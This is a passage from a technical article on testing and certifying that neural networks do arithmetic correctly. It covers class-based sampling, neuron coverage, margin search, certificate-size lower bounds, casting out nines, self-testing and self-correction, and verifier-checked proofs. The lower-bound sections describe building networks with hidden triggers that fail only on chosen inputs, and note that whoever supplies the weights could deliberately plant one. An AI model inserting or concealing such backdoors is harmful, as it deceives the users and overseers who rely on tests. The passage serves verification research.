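Together, these sums make up less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the domain. They are evidence about the rest only if the network gets either every member of a class right or every member wrong. If this held for all 59,049 patterns, one correct answer per pattern would prove the network correct on all 10²⁰ pairs. Each answer would cover about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ pairs on average.

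The classes are based on the school method, which the network may not use. The assumption that it does is plausible for a transformer like the ones Kruthoff examined, which add the digits in each column and then apply the carries. It is much less plausible for a network that represents whole numbers as points on a helix. Test results alone can't show which kind of network it is, so a tester who wants to rely on the assumption needs evidence from inside the network.

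Inputs that seem to belong in one class can differ in several known ways that affect a model's accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' problems, two columns can both have an incoming carry of 1 but have potentials of 1.5 and 1.01. The model is reliable on the first column and close to guessing on the second. A test suite that grouped columns only by incoming carry would probably miss this difference.

Testing only some lengths can also hide failures. Jelassi and colleagues trained a network to multiply numbers of up to five digits by three-digit numbers, and added some longer examples, all with an even number of digits. The network learned to handle the longer even lengths but not the odd ones. Tests at only 10, 20 and 30 digits would have missed this failure.

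Testing several random members of each class gives some protection. If all 300 answers sampled from a class are correct, the zero-failure bound puts that class's error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Doing this for every column pattern takes 17.7 million sums, which is practical for a small network. But the confidence level applies to each class separately, so with this many classes, a few with higher error rates could still pass. The tests would almost certainly miss an isolated error, such as one wrong answer among the 45 billion pairs with the longest carry.

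### Neuron coverage

Another approach is to choose tests by what they do inside the network. Software engineers routinely measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. This is useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input often reached 100% code coverage while activating less than 10% of the neurons, the individual computing units of the network. They proposed measuring the neurons instead:

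neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a chosen output level on at least one test ÷ all neurons

DeepXplore changed test inputs step by step, both to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so the program can detect errors without knowing the right answer. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including a self-driving model that steered into a guard rail when the image of the road was slightly darkened.

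Neuron coverage is probably not the reason these errors were found. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such successes more likely came from the search for inputs that fool the network. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether coverage helps by modifying existing attack methods to reward it. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural-looking inputs.

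Researchers have proposed many refinements since, but the evidence for them is still poor. One prominent measure scores coverage by how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests.

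For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* by Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), who tried seven coverage measures on transformers. They added noise to ordinary inputs and found that the noisy inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than those that did not. They call coverage largely a placebo for finding errors. It was better at showing whether a test set was varied, correctly reflecting how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations. Their tasks involved ordinary text, such as classifying news, so the figures may not apply to arithmetic.

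More basically, neuron coverage is likely to help little with a learned adder because a test can activate a neuron without showing that it works correctly. If a neuron that detects carries activates for 5 + 5, the measure counts it as covered, even if it wrongly stays inactive for 1 + 9. The network may also lack a rule altogether, which leaves no neuron for that rule to test. For example, tests could activate every neuron in Quirke and colleagues' one-layer network without revealing that it gets 555 + 446 wrong.

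### Searching for failures

The margin is a more promising signal. A low margin means that the network nearly gave a wrong answer, so it may give one on a similar input. In Liu and colleagues' image experiment, the network answered 121 to 66 + 65, with a probability of 0.555 against 0.444 for the correct 131, a margin of −0.22 logits. Many sums that the network answers correctly may have margins just as small.

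For ten-digit addition, a simple search works as follows:

1. Start from a sum that the network gets right, and record the smallest margin among the digits of its answer.
2. Change one digit of one number. There are 20 digits with nine alternatives each, so this gives 180 neighbouring sums.
3. Compute the correct answer to each neighbour with an ordinary program, and measure the network's margin on it.
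4. Move to the neighbour with the lowest margin and repeat. A negative margin is an error. If no neighbour is lower, start again somewhere else.

One step takes 180 runs of the network on complete sums. A tester with access to the weights can use gradients to guess which changes will lower the margin most and try only those. The column patterns are good starting points because they include every arrangement of carries.

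The search depends on margins shrinking gradually as it approaches an error. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that margins do shrink this way in their model. When they shifted the model's internal values toward a larger or smaller carry, two wrong answers near a threshold changed after shifts of about 0.1 and 0.3, while two correct answers further from a threshold needed shifts of about 0.5. These are only four examples, but they fit the error curve.

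Some faults have no low-margin inputs nearby. A network that ignores carries caused by other carries may be confidently right on 545 + 446 and confidently wrong on 555 + 446, which differs by one digit. A search would find the error only if it happened to test that input. Errors may also be scattered, as they are in some networks trained to recognise correct binary additions, and then a low margin in one place does not help locate the next error.

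A search that finds an error proves that the network is not correct on the whole domain, but a search that finds none cannot be used to estimate the error rate, because the tester did not draw the inputs at random. Low-margin sums are worth keeping even when the network gets them right, because new errors may appear there after further training. Kim and colleagues make this point about inputs near a decision boundary in general.

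Once a search has found an error, random sampling can measure how far the problem extends. Suppose the failing sum has a carry that crosses seven columns. The tester can draw a few hundred random sums with carries at least that long and count the errors. About 1.35 × 10⁻⁷ of all pairs have such carries. If the network gets half of these wrong and everything else right, it fails on about 7 trillion pairs, or 7 in every 100 million. It would have a 99.9% chance of getting all 10,000 sums right in a uniformly random test.

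## When test examples cannot rule out every error

Correct answers on even carefully chosen test inputs don't prove that a network is correct on the others unless the tester can rule out every network that gets the test inputs right but makes errors elsewhere. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis worked out how many examples this takes. If the network could be even slightly larger than the task requires, the tester may have to try every input in the domain.

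### Certificate size

Suppose a tester knows that a program computes a + b, a × b or a − b, but not which. One example is enough to tell, because 3 and 2 give 5, 6 or 1. If a fourth candidate adds correctly except on 7,305 + 12, the tester must also try that pair when the first result is 5. If the candidates include one such program for every pair of numbers of up to ten digits, the tester has to try all 10²⁰ pairs to rule out all of these errors.

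The number of examples therefore depends on the other candidates as well as on the correct function. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis define it as follows, where the class is the set of all functions the network might compute:

certificate size = the size of the smallest set of examples such that every function in the class that fits them all is correct on the whole domain

The class might contain every function that a given network design can compute with some setting of its weights. The definition describes the best case, in which the tester knows where every candidate fails and picks the examples accordingly. A tester without that knowledge will usually need more examples.

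### One extra gate

The clearest result is for circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate, which is a simple model of a neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise. The circuits take n bits as input and give a yes-or-no answer.

The proof starts from a circuit that computes the correct function and has at least two layers:

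1. Choose t of the n input bits. Their possible settings divide the inputs into 2ᵗ blocks.
2. For each block, build a circuit that is wrong only there. Add one gate that outputs 1 exactly when the chosen bits match the block's pattern, and connect it to the output gate with a weight large enough to override everything else. Inside the block, the circuit now always gives the same answer, which can be whichever one is wrong for at least half of the block's inputs. Outside the block, the new gate outputs 0 and changes nothing.
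3. Each example lies in one block, so it can exclude only one of the 2ᵗ faulty circuits. If a tester uses fewer than 2ᵗ examples, at least one faulty circuit fits them all.

So if the class allows one more gate than the correct circuit uses, then

certificate size ≥ 2ᵗ

The choice of t is free. With t = n, every block is a single input, and the tester has to try all 2ⁿ.

Allowing one extra gate can make an easy function hard to certify. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give the example of a function that outputs 1 when exactly one input bit is 1 or when all of them are. Two gates are enough to compute it. Among circuits with at most two gates, its certificate size is n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2, which is 232 for 20 bits. Allowing a third gate raises that to 1,048,576, which is every possible input.

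The same construction works for arithmetic. A sum recogniser receives two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, and outputs whether the sum is right. It needs only two threshold gates. Adding a third gate can produce 2ⁿ faulty recognisers, one for each value of the first number, that accept any proposed sum when the first number has that value. One of them accepts 37 + 5 = 99 and any other proposed sum whose first number is 37, but classifies all the rest correctly. For 32-bit numbers, there are 4.3 billion of these faulty recognisers, and a million examples exclude at most a million of them.

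Other kinds of circuit need more extra parts. Circuits whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs need up to two extra gates and one extra layer. If each gate can take only two inputs, the construction uses up to 2t + 2 extra gates, so doubling the bound adds about two gates.

### One extra attention head

For transformers, the spare parts are one attention head in the last layer and six more numbers in the network's internal state at each position. An attention head is a component that collects information from other positions in the input.

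Four of the six numbers mark each position as matching the block's pattern, contradicting it or not belonging to it. The new head scores contradictions 2, matches 1 and all other positions 0. It collects information only from the positions with the highest score. If any bit contradicts the pattern, the head collects information only from contradicting positions and returns 0. If all the chosen bits match, it returns 1. The last two numbers carry this result to the output, where it overrides the original answer. The rest of the proof is the same, so the certificate size is again at least 2ᵗ.

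This theorem covers transformers with a fixed input length, a yes-or-no answer and attention restricted to the highest-scoring positions. Ordinary transformers spread their attention over all positions, but they can approximate this behaviour if the scores are far enough apart. The result therefore probably applies to them too, though the theorem does not prove it.

Most trained networks have much more spare capacity than this. The small transformers that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained have about 205,000 parameters, while AdderBoard's leading trained adder has 62.

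### Tolerating some errors

Accepting a network that is nearly always right may make certification easier, depending on how the tester measures errors. Each faulty model in the proof is wrong on at least half of its block, which is at least 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ inputs, so a tester who tolerates fewer errors than this still has to exclude all 2ᵗ of them.

Two 32-bit numbers give 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A tester would need at least 2⁵³ examples, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, to guarantee at most 1,000 errors across them. For an error rate of at most 0.1%, the same argument gives a minimum of only 256 examples, even for longer inputs. The true number is higher, but it stays manageable because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class.

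The fixed rate is easier to certify because it permits more errors as the domain grows, up to 1.8 × 10¹⁶ in this example.

### When each step can read the earlier ones

Testing every input of a fixed length would show whether the network makes any errors at that length. Mohsenvand proved that no finite test can show that a network is correct at every length if each of its steps can read all the earlier ones, as happens when a language model writes out its working.

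His counterexample is a very simple memory task. The network starts in state u, and after each event it has to write u again. This is like adding a long row of zeros, where the carry must stay at 0. The network has two parts. One is a lookup that adds R to the logit of the last state written, which is always the right choice. The other is an attention head that adds to the logit of a wrong state, v:

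push towards v = 4R × k ÷ (S + n)

Here n is the number of symbols after the first one, k is how many of them are events, and S is the weight the head gives to the first symbol. In a short text, S is much larger than n and the push is small. As the text grows, events make up about half of it and the push rises towards 2R. Once the push passes R, the network writes v, and the lookup keeps copying the mistake from then on.

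For any finite set of tests, there is a value of S that makes the network pass them all and fail later. If the longest test has M symbols, S = 3M + 5 will do. With M = 100 and R = 10 logits, the margin changes as follows:

| Step | Margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 |
| 46 (the last within 100 symbols) | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 151 | 0.02 |
| 152 | −0.02 |

A tester who recorded the margins might notice the decline, but a larger S can make it arbitrarily small within the tested lengths. The error still occurs, but on longer inputs. A similar choice of S gives a network that is exact on every input up to a chosen length and wrong on one two steps longer. Mohsenvand describes the theorem as an instance of Moore's 1956 result that no finite experiment can identify a machine if there is no limit on how many internal states it may have.

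The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and lets S be as large as necessary. Real weights have limited precision, so a given design allows only finitely many networks, and some finite test could in principle separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones, but it could be too long to run. S grows exponentially with the head's score for the first symbol, and in exact arithmetic a score of 100 would delay the first error by more than 10⁴³ steps.

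A network that reads its own working is not necessarily wrong. The same network is exact at every length if it sees only the current state and event at each step, as in Mohsenvand's own system. He also proved that a network that reads its earlier steps is exact at every length if those steps move every logit by at most τ and the margin of every single step exceeds 2τ. A finite set of tests can't establish the limit on logit changes for every possible text, so the tester has to derive it from the weights.

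### Does training produce such networks?

These proofs may not apply to trained networks, because people built the faulty models by hand and training might never produce a hidden trigger. If it never does, training can produce far fewer functions than the design can compute, and a modest set of examples might be enough to certify a trained network.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave this question open in theory, but they also ran experiments. They trained 150 small transformers to recognise correct binary sums at each of three lengths: 8, 10 and 12 bits. For every pair of numbers, they used the correct sum and every sum that differs from it in one bit. They also gave the networks the correct carries and column totals during training. Every 500 training steps, they ran two fixed checks of up to 20,000 pairs each, and accepted a network only if it made no errors on either. They then tested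 the accepted networks on the quarter of all pairs they had held back.

| Bits per number | Networks with errors (of 150) | Median errors per faulty network | Examples in the held-out test | Fewest examples that expose every faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 163,840 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3,145,728 | 10 |
| 12 | 44 | 15.5 | 58,720,256 | 40 |

At 10 bits, each of the 150 networks answered 480,000 examples correctly in the two checks, but ten still made errors on the held-out test. No two of the ten made the same error, so a tester who knew where the errors were would need ten examples to expose all ten networks. A tester drawing at random from the held-out set, without repeats, would need 3,010,601 examples for a 95% chance of doing so.

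This number, about 96% of the set, is so high mainly because one network made only one error. The ten networks made 72 errors in total, all on different inputs. This is unsurprising, since 72 inputs picked at random from 3.1 million would almost certainly all be different. Still, testing any one of these networks on every held-out input that the other nine got wrong would not have revealed any of its errors.

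The errors were concentrated in certain cases, however. At 10 bits, 65 of the 72 errors involved either a correct sum or one made wrong by flipping one of its three highest bits, and these cases make up only a third of the test. A tester who focused on them would have found errors sooner. But one faulty 12-bit network made no errors on such cases.

The two checks covered about 36% of all possible pairs at 8 bits but only 0.24% at 12 bits, so they were much less likely to catch an error at 12 bits. The held-out test also grew, giving each network more chances to fail. The rise from 1 to 44 faulty networks therefore does not necessarily mean that longer sums are harder to learn.

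The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce networks that pass a strict check and still make rare errors, often in different places, but not that it produces anything like the 2ᵗ kinds of failure in the proofs. The sets of 10 and 40 examples are tiny, and they are valid only for the networks that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained and for the held-out inputs. The objection also depends on honest training, because someone who supplies a network's weights could follow the proof to add a trigger deliberately.

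György and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect ordinary training to miss rare cases. Their example is a network that has to learn whether a number a is greater than or equal to a number b, which is the same as deciding whether the subtraction a − b ends without a borrow. The rules "a ≥ b" and "a > b" give different answers only when the two numbers are equal, which happens about once in 4.3 billion random pairs of 32-bit numbers.

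If we swap the two numbers in every training example and reverse every answer, examples of "a ≥ b" become examples of "a > b". A standard fully connected network treats all input positions and both answers alike at the start of training, so it is as likely to learn "a > b" from the changed examples as "a ≥ b" from the originals. The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal. If no training example has two equal numbers, the examples fit both rules, and the network learns "a ≥ b" at most half the time. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 2.1 billion random examples, the network has at least a 25% chance of failing to learn "a ≥ b" exactly.

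Training may introduce errors into a network that starts out correct. György and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Van den Broeck in which a transformer's initial weights solved a logical reasoning task exactly, but standard training on the same task could then make the network less accurate.

### Guarantees of exact learning

The result about comparing numbers applies to random examples. A teacher who knows the rule can choose the examples and needs far fewer. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on d bits, which includes both comparison rules, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples that teaches it exactly. Two 32-bit numbers have 64 bits in total, so the teacher needs at most 130 examples instead of billions.

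The guarantee holds only if the learner chooses the linear rule that separates the yes and no examples by the widest possible gap. György and colleagues expect a multi-layer network to do very poorly with the same examples. They found that even for a linear learner, standard gradient descent reached the exact rule very slowly.

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee for binary addition and multiplication. They break the procedure into small rules, such as how to add one pair of bits or where to move a carry, and use each rule as a training example instead of using complete sums. Training the network to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, although there are about a million possible pairs. At each step, the network applies every rule that matches the current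 state, and software rounds the output to 0s and 1s and feeds it back in. The sum is complete after at most 20 steps.

The proof works because the training examples are encoded so that no two of them overlap. The network's average output for each bit is then a weighted vote, in which rules that match the current state have a positive weight and rules that don't match have a small negative one. A bit that should be 1 comes out positive as long as fewer than four non-matching rules would also set it to 1, and there is never more than one such rule.

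This guarantee rests on several strong assumptions:

- The network has two layers and is infinitely wide. Back de Luca and colleagues also trained real networks with 50,000 hidden units, but to rearrange bits rather than to add.
- Someone supplies all the rules, already separated and encoded, so the network does not have to discover how to add.
- The answer is an average over many separately trained networks. The number required grows with the square of the number of bits, and the result is exact with high probability rather than with certainty.
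- The length of the numbers is fixed. Longer numbers require retraining.

These conditions are far from those of a language model that learned addition from ordinary text, or even of the sum recognisers in the experiment. The theorem shows that gradient descent can learn exact arithmetic in principle, but it can't show that a particular network trained in the usual way has done so.

Other trained networks have performed well far beyond the lengths they trained on. Mohsenvand lists several that learned to add and multiply from scratch, including those in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* by Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025). Correct answers at such lengths are good evidence that a network has learned a general rule, but they cover only a finite number of examples. Mohsenvand also cites small recurrent networks by Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) that have been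 proved to add numbers of any length. Their training favoured networks with a short description.

### Looking at the weights

The lower bounds in this section apply to a tester who sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who can inspect the network may need no examples at all. The two-gate sum recogniser shows how large the difference can be. Let D be the proposed sum minus the two numbers, and let M = 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is larger than any possible D. The circuit is:

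first gate: output 1 if D ≥ 1, otherwise 0

output gate: accept if D − M × (first gate) ≥ 0, otherwise reject

If the proposed sum is right, D is 0 and the circuit accepts it. If the proposed sum is too small, D is negative, the first gate outputs 0 and the circuit rejects it. If it is too large, the first gate outputs 1, but D is less than M, so D − M is negative and the circuit rejects it. These three cases prove that the circuit is correct for every input at every length. A tester who knew only that the circuit had at most three gates would need at least 2ⁿ examples to reach the same conclusion.

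Anyone inspecting the weights would also spot the faulty versions, because each has a third gate with a very large weight. A trigger spread across the 205,000 parameters of a trained transformer would be much harder to spot, and proving that no trigger exists would take far more work than checking three cases.

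## Checking answers with arithmetic identities

Ruling out every error in advance can take as many test examples as there are inputs. Checking each answer as the network gives it often takes much less computation. Correct answers satisfy known arithmetic identities that wrong answers often break, so a checker can find errors without having the right answer.

### Remainders

Casting out nines is the oldest check of this kind. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9, because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1. So if we add up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit remains, the two sides of a correct sum reduce to the same digit. Quirke and colleagues' one-layer network gives 0901 as the answer to 555 + 446. The two numbers reduce to 6 and 5, which add up to 11, and 11 reduces to 2. The answer must be wrong because 901 reduces to 1.

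This check catches every answer whose only error is one lost carry. Losing a carry makes the answer too small by a power of ten, which lowers the remainder by 1. But the check never catches two swapped digits, because swapping digits does not change their sum. Here, 1010 would pass even though the correct answer is 1001. An answer with nine lost carries would also pass, and so would one with a carry missing in one place and an extra carry in another.

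Casting out elevens, which alternately adds and subtracts the digits, catches swaps of neighbouring digits. Neither it nor casting out nines catches swaps of digits two places apart. A wrong answer with no particular pattern passes casting out nines about one time in nine.

A fixed divisor has fixed blind spots. The remedy is to draw a prime p at random after the network has answered, and compare remainders modulo p (after division by p). For a product, the check is

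(a mod p) × (b mod p) mod p = answer mod p

A wrong answer passes only if p divides the difference between it and the true product, so

miss probability = primes in the pool that divide the difference ÷ all primes in the pool

Suppose a network multiplies two 1,000-digit numbers and gives a wrong answer of up to 2,000 digits. The answer differs from the true product by less than 10²⁰⁰⁰, so at most 222 primes above a billion can divide the difference. The wrong answer passes the check only if the chosen prime is one of these. There are 47,374,753 primes between one and two billion, so if the prime is picked at random from that range, the chance of passing is at most about 1 in 213,000. Checking with a second, independently chosen prime lowers this to about 1 in 45 billion.

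The bound applies to every wrong answer that does not depend on p, whatever the pattern of its errors. The check needs one pass through about 4,000 digits, while school multiplication takes a million single-digit products. The check saves no time for sums, because adding the numbers again is just as quick.

### Consistency tests

A tester can also ask the network several related questions and compare its answers. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. For addition, the obvious identities are:

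- a + b = b + a
- (a + b) + c = a + (b + c)
- a + 0 = a

If a network breaks one of these identities, at least one of its answers is wrong, but passing is much weaker evidence that its answers are right. A network that looks for carries only in each column's own two digits gives 0901 for both 555 + 446 and 446 + 555, so swapping the numbers doesn't reveal that the correct answer is 1001. A network that ignored carries altogether would answer 991, yet it would pass all three tests on every input, because adding digits column by column without carrying also satisfies these identities.

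A better test compares neighbouring sums, with an ordinary program adding the 1 on the right:

answer to (a + 1) + b = answer to a + b, plus 1

The network without carries fails the neighbour test here because it answers 9 to 4 + 5 and 0 to 5 + 5, and it would fail on about 18% of random pairs. But the test could easily miss a different fault. If a network's answers were too large by 7 whenever a is at least five billion, it would be wrong on half the domain of ten-digit numbers, yet it would fail the test only when a is exactly 4,999,999,999.

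### Self-testing

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, showed how to turn such tests into a guarantee. The key property is linearity, which here means that a function f preserves addition:

f(x) + f(z) = f(x + z)

Multiplication by a fixed number k modulo m, f(x) = kx mod m, satisfies the identity f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z) modulo m. We can test a network for this by drawing x and z at random, running the network on x, z and x + z, and checking whether its outputs satisfy the identity. An ordinary program does the additions.

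According to the MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, if the test fails with probability δ < 1/16, some linear function agrees with f on all but at most 2δ of the inputs. A network that fails 1% of these tests therefore differs from a linear function on at most 2% of inputs. According to Goldreich's *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (2016), if f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of inputs, each test fails with probability at least ε/2 or 0.1666, whichever is smaller.

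The test is good evidence that a function is close to linear only if the failure rate is low. The MIT notes include an example by Coppersmith in which f(x) is 0, 1 or −1 when x leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3. The test fails only when x and z both leave a remainder of 1 or both leave a remainder of 2, so f passes 7/9 of the time. Yet every linear function disagrees with f on at least two thirds of inputs.

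Even a perfect score shows only that f is linear, and it may be the wrong linear function. A network that always outputs 0 passes every time, as does one that multiplies by 2k instead of k. The neighbour test, which here is f(x + 1) = f(x) + k, rules out both.

*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a tester for modular multiplication that combines linearity tests and neighbour tests. With at least 99% probability, it passes a program with an error rate of at most 1/864 (0.12%) and fails one with an error rate of at least 1/16 (6.25%). Between these rates, it may pass or fail the program. This confidence level requires about 6,900 linearity tests and 190 neighbour tests, which together make about 21,000 calls to the program.

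If an ordinary program can supply the right answers, comparing the network's answers with them takes much less computation than self-testing. But self-testing has the advantage of not relying on a second program for the same task, which, as Warmbrand points out, may contain the same mistake.

Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991), in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, extended the approach to functions that a program computes only approximately. The identities then need a tolerance, because if each answer may be off by up to e, f(x) + f(z) and f(x + z) may differ by up to 3e even when the program works as intended.

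### Self-correction

Once we know that a network is right on most inputs, we can use it to get the right answer on any particular input. To multiply x by y modulo m, draw r and s at random from 0 to m − 1 and use

xy = (x − r)(y − s) + (x − r)s + r(y − s) + rs

with everything modulo m. The network computes the four products, and an ordinary program does the additions and subtractions. For 37 × 52 modulo 100, with r = 81 and s = 15, the network has to compute 56 × 37, 56 × 15, 81 × 37 and 81 × 15. The correct results are 72, 40, 97 and 15. They add up to 224, or 24 modulo 100, which matches 37 × 52 = 1,924.

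Whatever x and y are, each of the four questions, taken alone, is a uniformly random pair. Each possible value of x − r comes from exactly one r, so x − r is as random as r. The same is true of y − s, and r and s are independent. If the network is wrong on 1% of all pairs, it has a 1% chance of getting each question wrong, so the chance that at least one of the four answers is wrong is at most 4%.

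To reduce this further, repeat the run with new values of r and s and take the most common result. For 11 runs, at least six would have to go wrong to produce a wrong majority:

P(six or more of 11 wrong) ≤ Σ C(11, j) × 0.04ʲ × 0.96¹¹⁻ʲ, for j from 6 to 11, ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶

So 44 calls produce a final answer that is wrong at most about twice in a million attempts. Warmbrand's version works even if the network is wrong on up to 1/16 of pairs, but it needs 166 runs to reduce the chance of a wrong answer to one in a million.

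This method still works when errors are clustered. Suppose the network gets every product wrong when the first factor is in the lowest 1% of the range. A user who asks for one of these products directly always gets a wrong answer. The corrector instead asks for four products, two with first factor x − r and two with first factor r, so a run goes wrong at most 2% of the time. A deliberate trigger on one pair is also harmless, because the random questions almost never include that pair.

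Correction makes a simple random test much more useful. If a network gets 10,000 uniformly random products right, its error rate could still be 0.03%, and those errors may include every product a particular user needs. At that rate, a corrected run on any input is wrong at most 0.12% of the time, and a majority vote of three runs is wrong at most about four times in a million. The corrector requires only that errors be rare, and our confidence that they are is still the 95% from the original test.

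The method's first requirement makes it useless for learned addition. A corrector for sums would need a trusted adder to add up the pieces, and that adder could compute the original sum directly.

The network also has to be a fixed function. If a language model's context includes its earlier answers, or someone changes its weights between calls, the tested error rate may no longer apply. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) studies an extreme version of this problem, where an adversary can erase or change t of the function's values at each query. Its linearity test needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε + log t, where ε is the smallest departure from linearity that the test has to detect. Because the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of t, even a powerful adversary adds few queries.

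Finally, the random pieces have to wrap around at the end of the range, as they do in modular arithmetic. For ordinary ten-digit multiplication, let M = 10¹⁰ and split the factors into random pieces x₁, x₂ and y₁, y₂ below M, so that x = x₁ + x₂ − cM and y = y₁ + y₂ − dM, where c and d are 0 or 1. Then

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂ − cMy − dMx − cdM²

The network again computes four products of numbers within its domain. The other terms need no real multiplication, because multiplying by M only appends ten zeros.

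### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a network to supply evidence for each answer. A short hand-written program, called the verifier, accepts or rejects the answer after seeing the evidence. In general, the verifier may ask the network questions over several rounds. It must have two properties:

completeness: for every input, some prover can always get the right answer accepted

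soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can get it accepted with a probability above s

Both properties hold for every input, but a network's verifiability is an average over a stated distribution. It is the probability that the network produces an answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. A network with verifiability β is correct with probability at least β − s on inputs from that distribution.

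Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks:

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

53 divides both 212 and 159

No proof can make a wrong answer pass both checks, so the soundness error s is 0. Every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so the first check excludes 51. The answer 106 passes the first check because it equals 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, but it fails the second because it does not divide 159.

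Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

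Getting the answer right was much easier than proving it. The network in the second row failed to prove about 39% of its correct answers, so a user who relied on the verifier would have to discard them. The reinforcement learning stage, in which the network wrote its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted, took more than a month on one graphics processor. Training with intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor, worked better and took about 75 minutes per run. The networks also proved some answers that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than repeat those steps.

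Each task needs its own verifier and, with these training methods, its own network. The approach is worthwhile only when checking an answer is easier than computing it, which rules out addition. For long products, the random-prime check can already verify the answer without a proof from the network.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, and points out that Amit and colleagues rely on a hand-crafted one. A learned verifier could handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write a check, but its soundness is then another claim about a trained network. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which trains verifiers for step-by-step reasoning, shows that copying a perfect verifier's past decisions can fail. The verifier's feedback affects what the model writes next, so a copy may face cases that those decisions don't cover.

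Verifiers have become more common in training models than in checking their answers afterward. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely adopted technique for language models, as an implementation of their own reinforcement method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. A verifier that runs only during training may make the network more accurate, but it gives users no guarantee about any particular answer.

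### One answer or the whole model

A sound check of one answer relies only on the verifier being correct, so it is valid however unreliable the network is and remains valid after retraining. But it doesn't ensure that the network will have an acceptable answer to the next question. Even the best network in the divisor experiment had no accepted proof for 4% of pairs, and a user would need another way to answer those.

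A certificate for the model covers every input in advance, so users don't have to check individual answers, but it applies only to the verified weights.

Self-correction also gives a guarantee for every input in advance, though each answer has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee applies to the network together with the program that splits the questions and combines the answers. The network alone may still get some inputs wrong every time.

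## Testing every input, or every step, when there are finitely many

The most direct way to show that a network is right on every input is to run it on every input and compare each answer with that of an ordinary program. For a small domain this is easy. Addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, has 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs. At a million evaluations a second, the costs are:

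| Task | Input pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | 0.01 seconds |
| Numbers below 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| Numbers below 10⁶ | 10¹² | 12 days |
| Numbers below 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

Each extra digit in both numbers multiplies the time needed to test every pair by 100, so a computer a thousand times faster can only handle numbers one and a half digits longer in the same time.

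When there are few enough inputs to test them all, enumeration works on any network, however it computes its answers. It requires that the same input always give the same output and that the program supplying the right answers be correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a network that imitates an 8-bit arithmetic-logic unit, the part of a processor that does simple operations on whole numbers. They checked all 327,680 inputs (five operations on each of 65,536 pairs of numbers) in 4.5 seconds and found no errors.

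They had a language model write that network's weights. They also trained three networks of the same design on 1% of the inputs and tested them on all the other 64,904 additions. The best of the three got 54.5% of these right. This figure needs no confidence interval because the test covered every input not used in training.

### Checking steps instead of inputs

Testing every case can verify addition of numbers of any length if the network adds one column at a time. Each column has two digits and an incoming carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A network that handles all 200 correctly will add numbers of any length correctly, provided that each step depends only on its own two digits and the carry from the previous step.

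The proof is by induction on the number of columns. After k columns, the claim is that

last k digits of a + last k digits of b = digits written so far + carry × 10ᵏ

This is true at the start, when everything is 0. If it is true after k columns and the network handles the next column correctly, then

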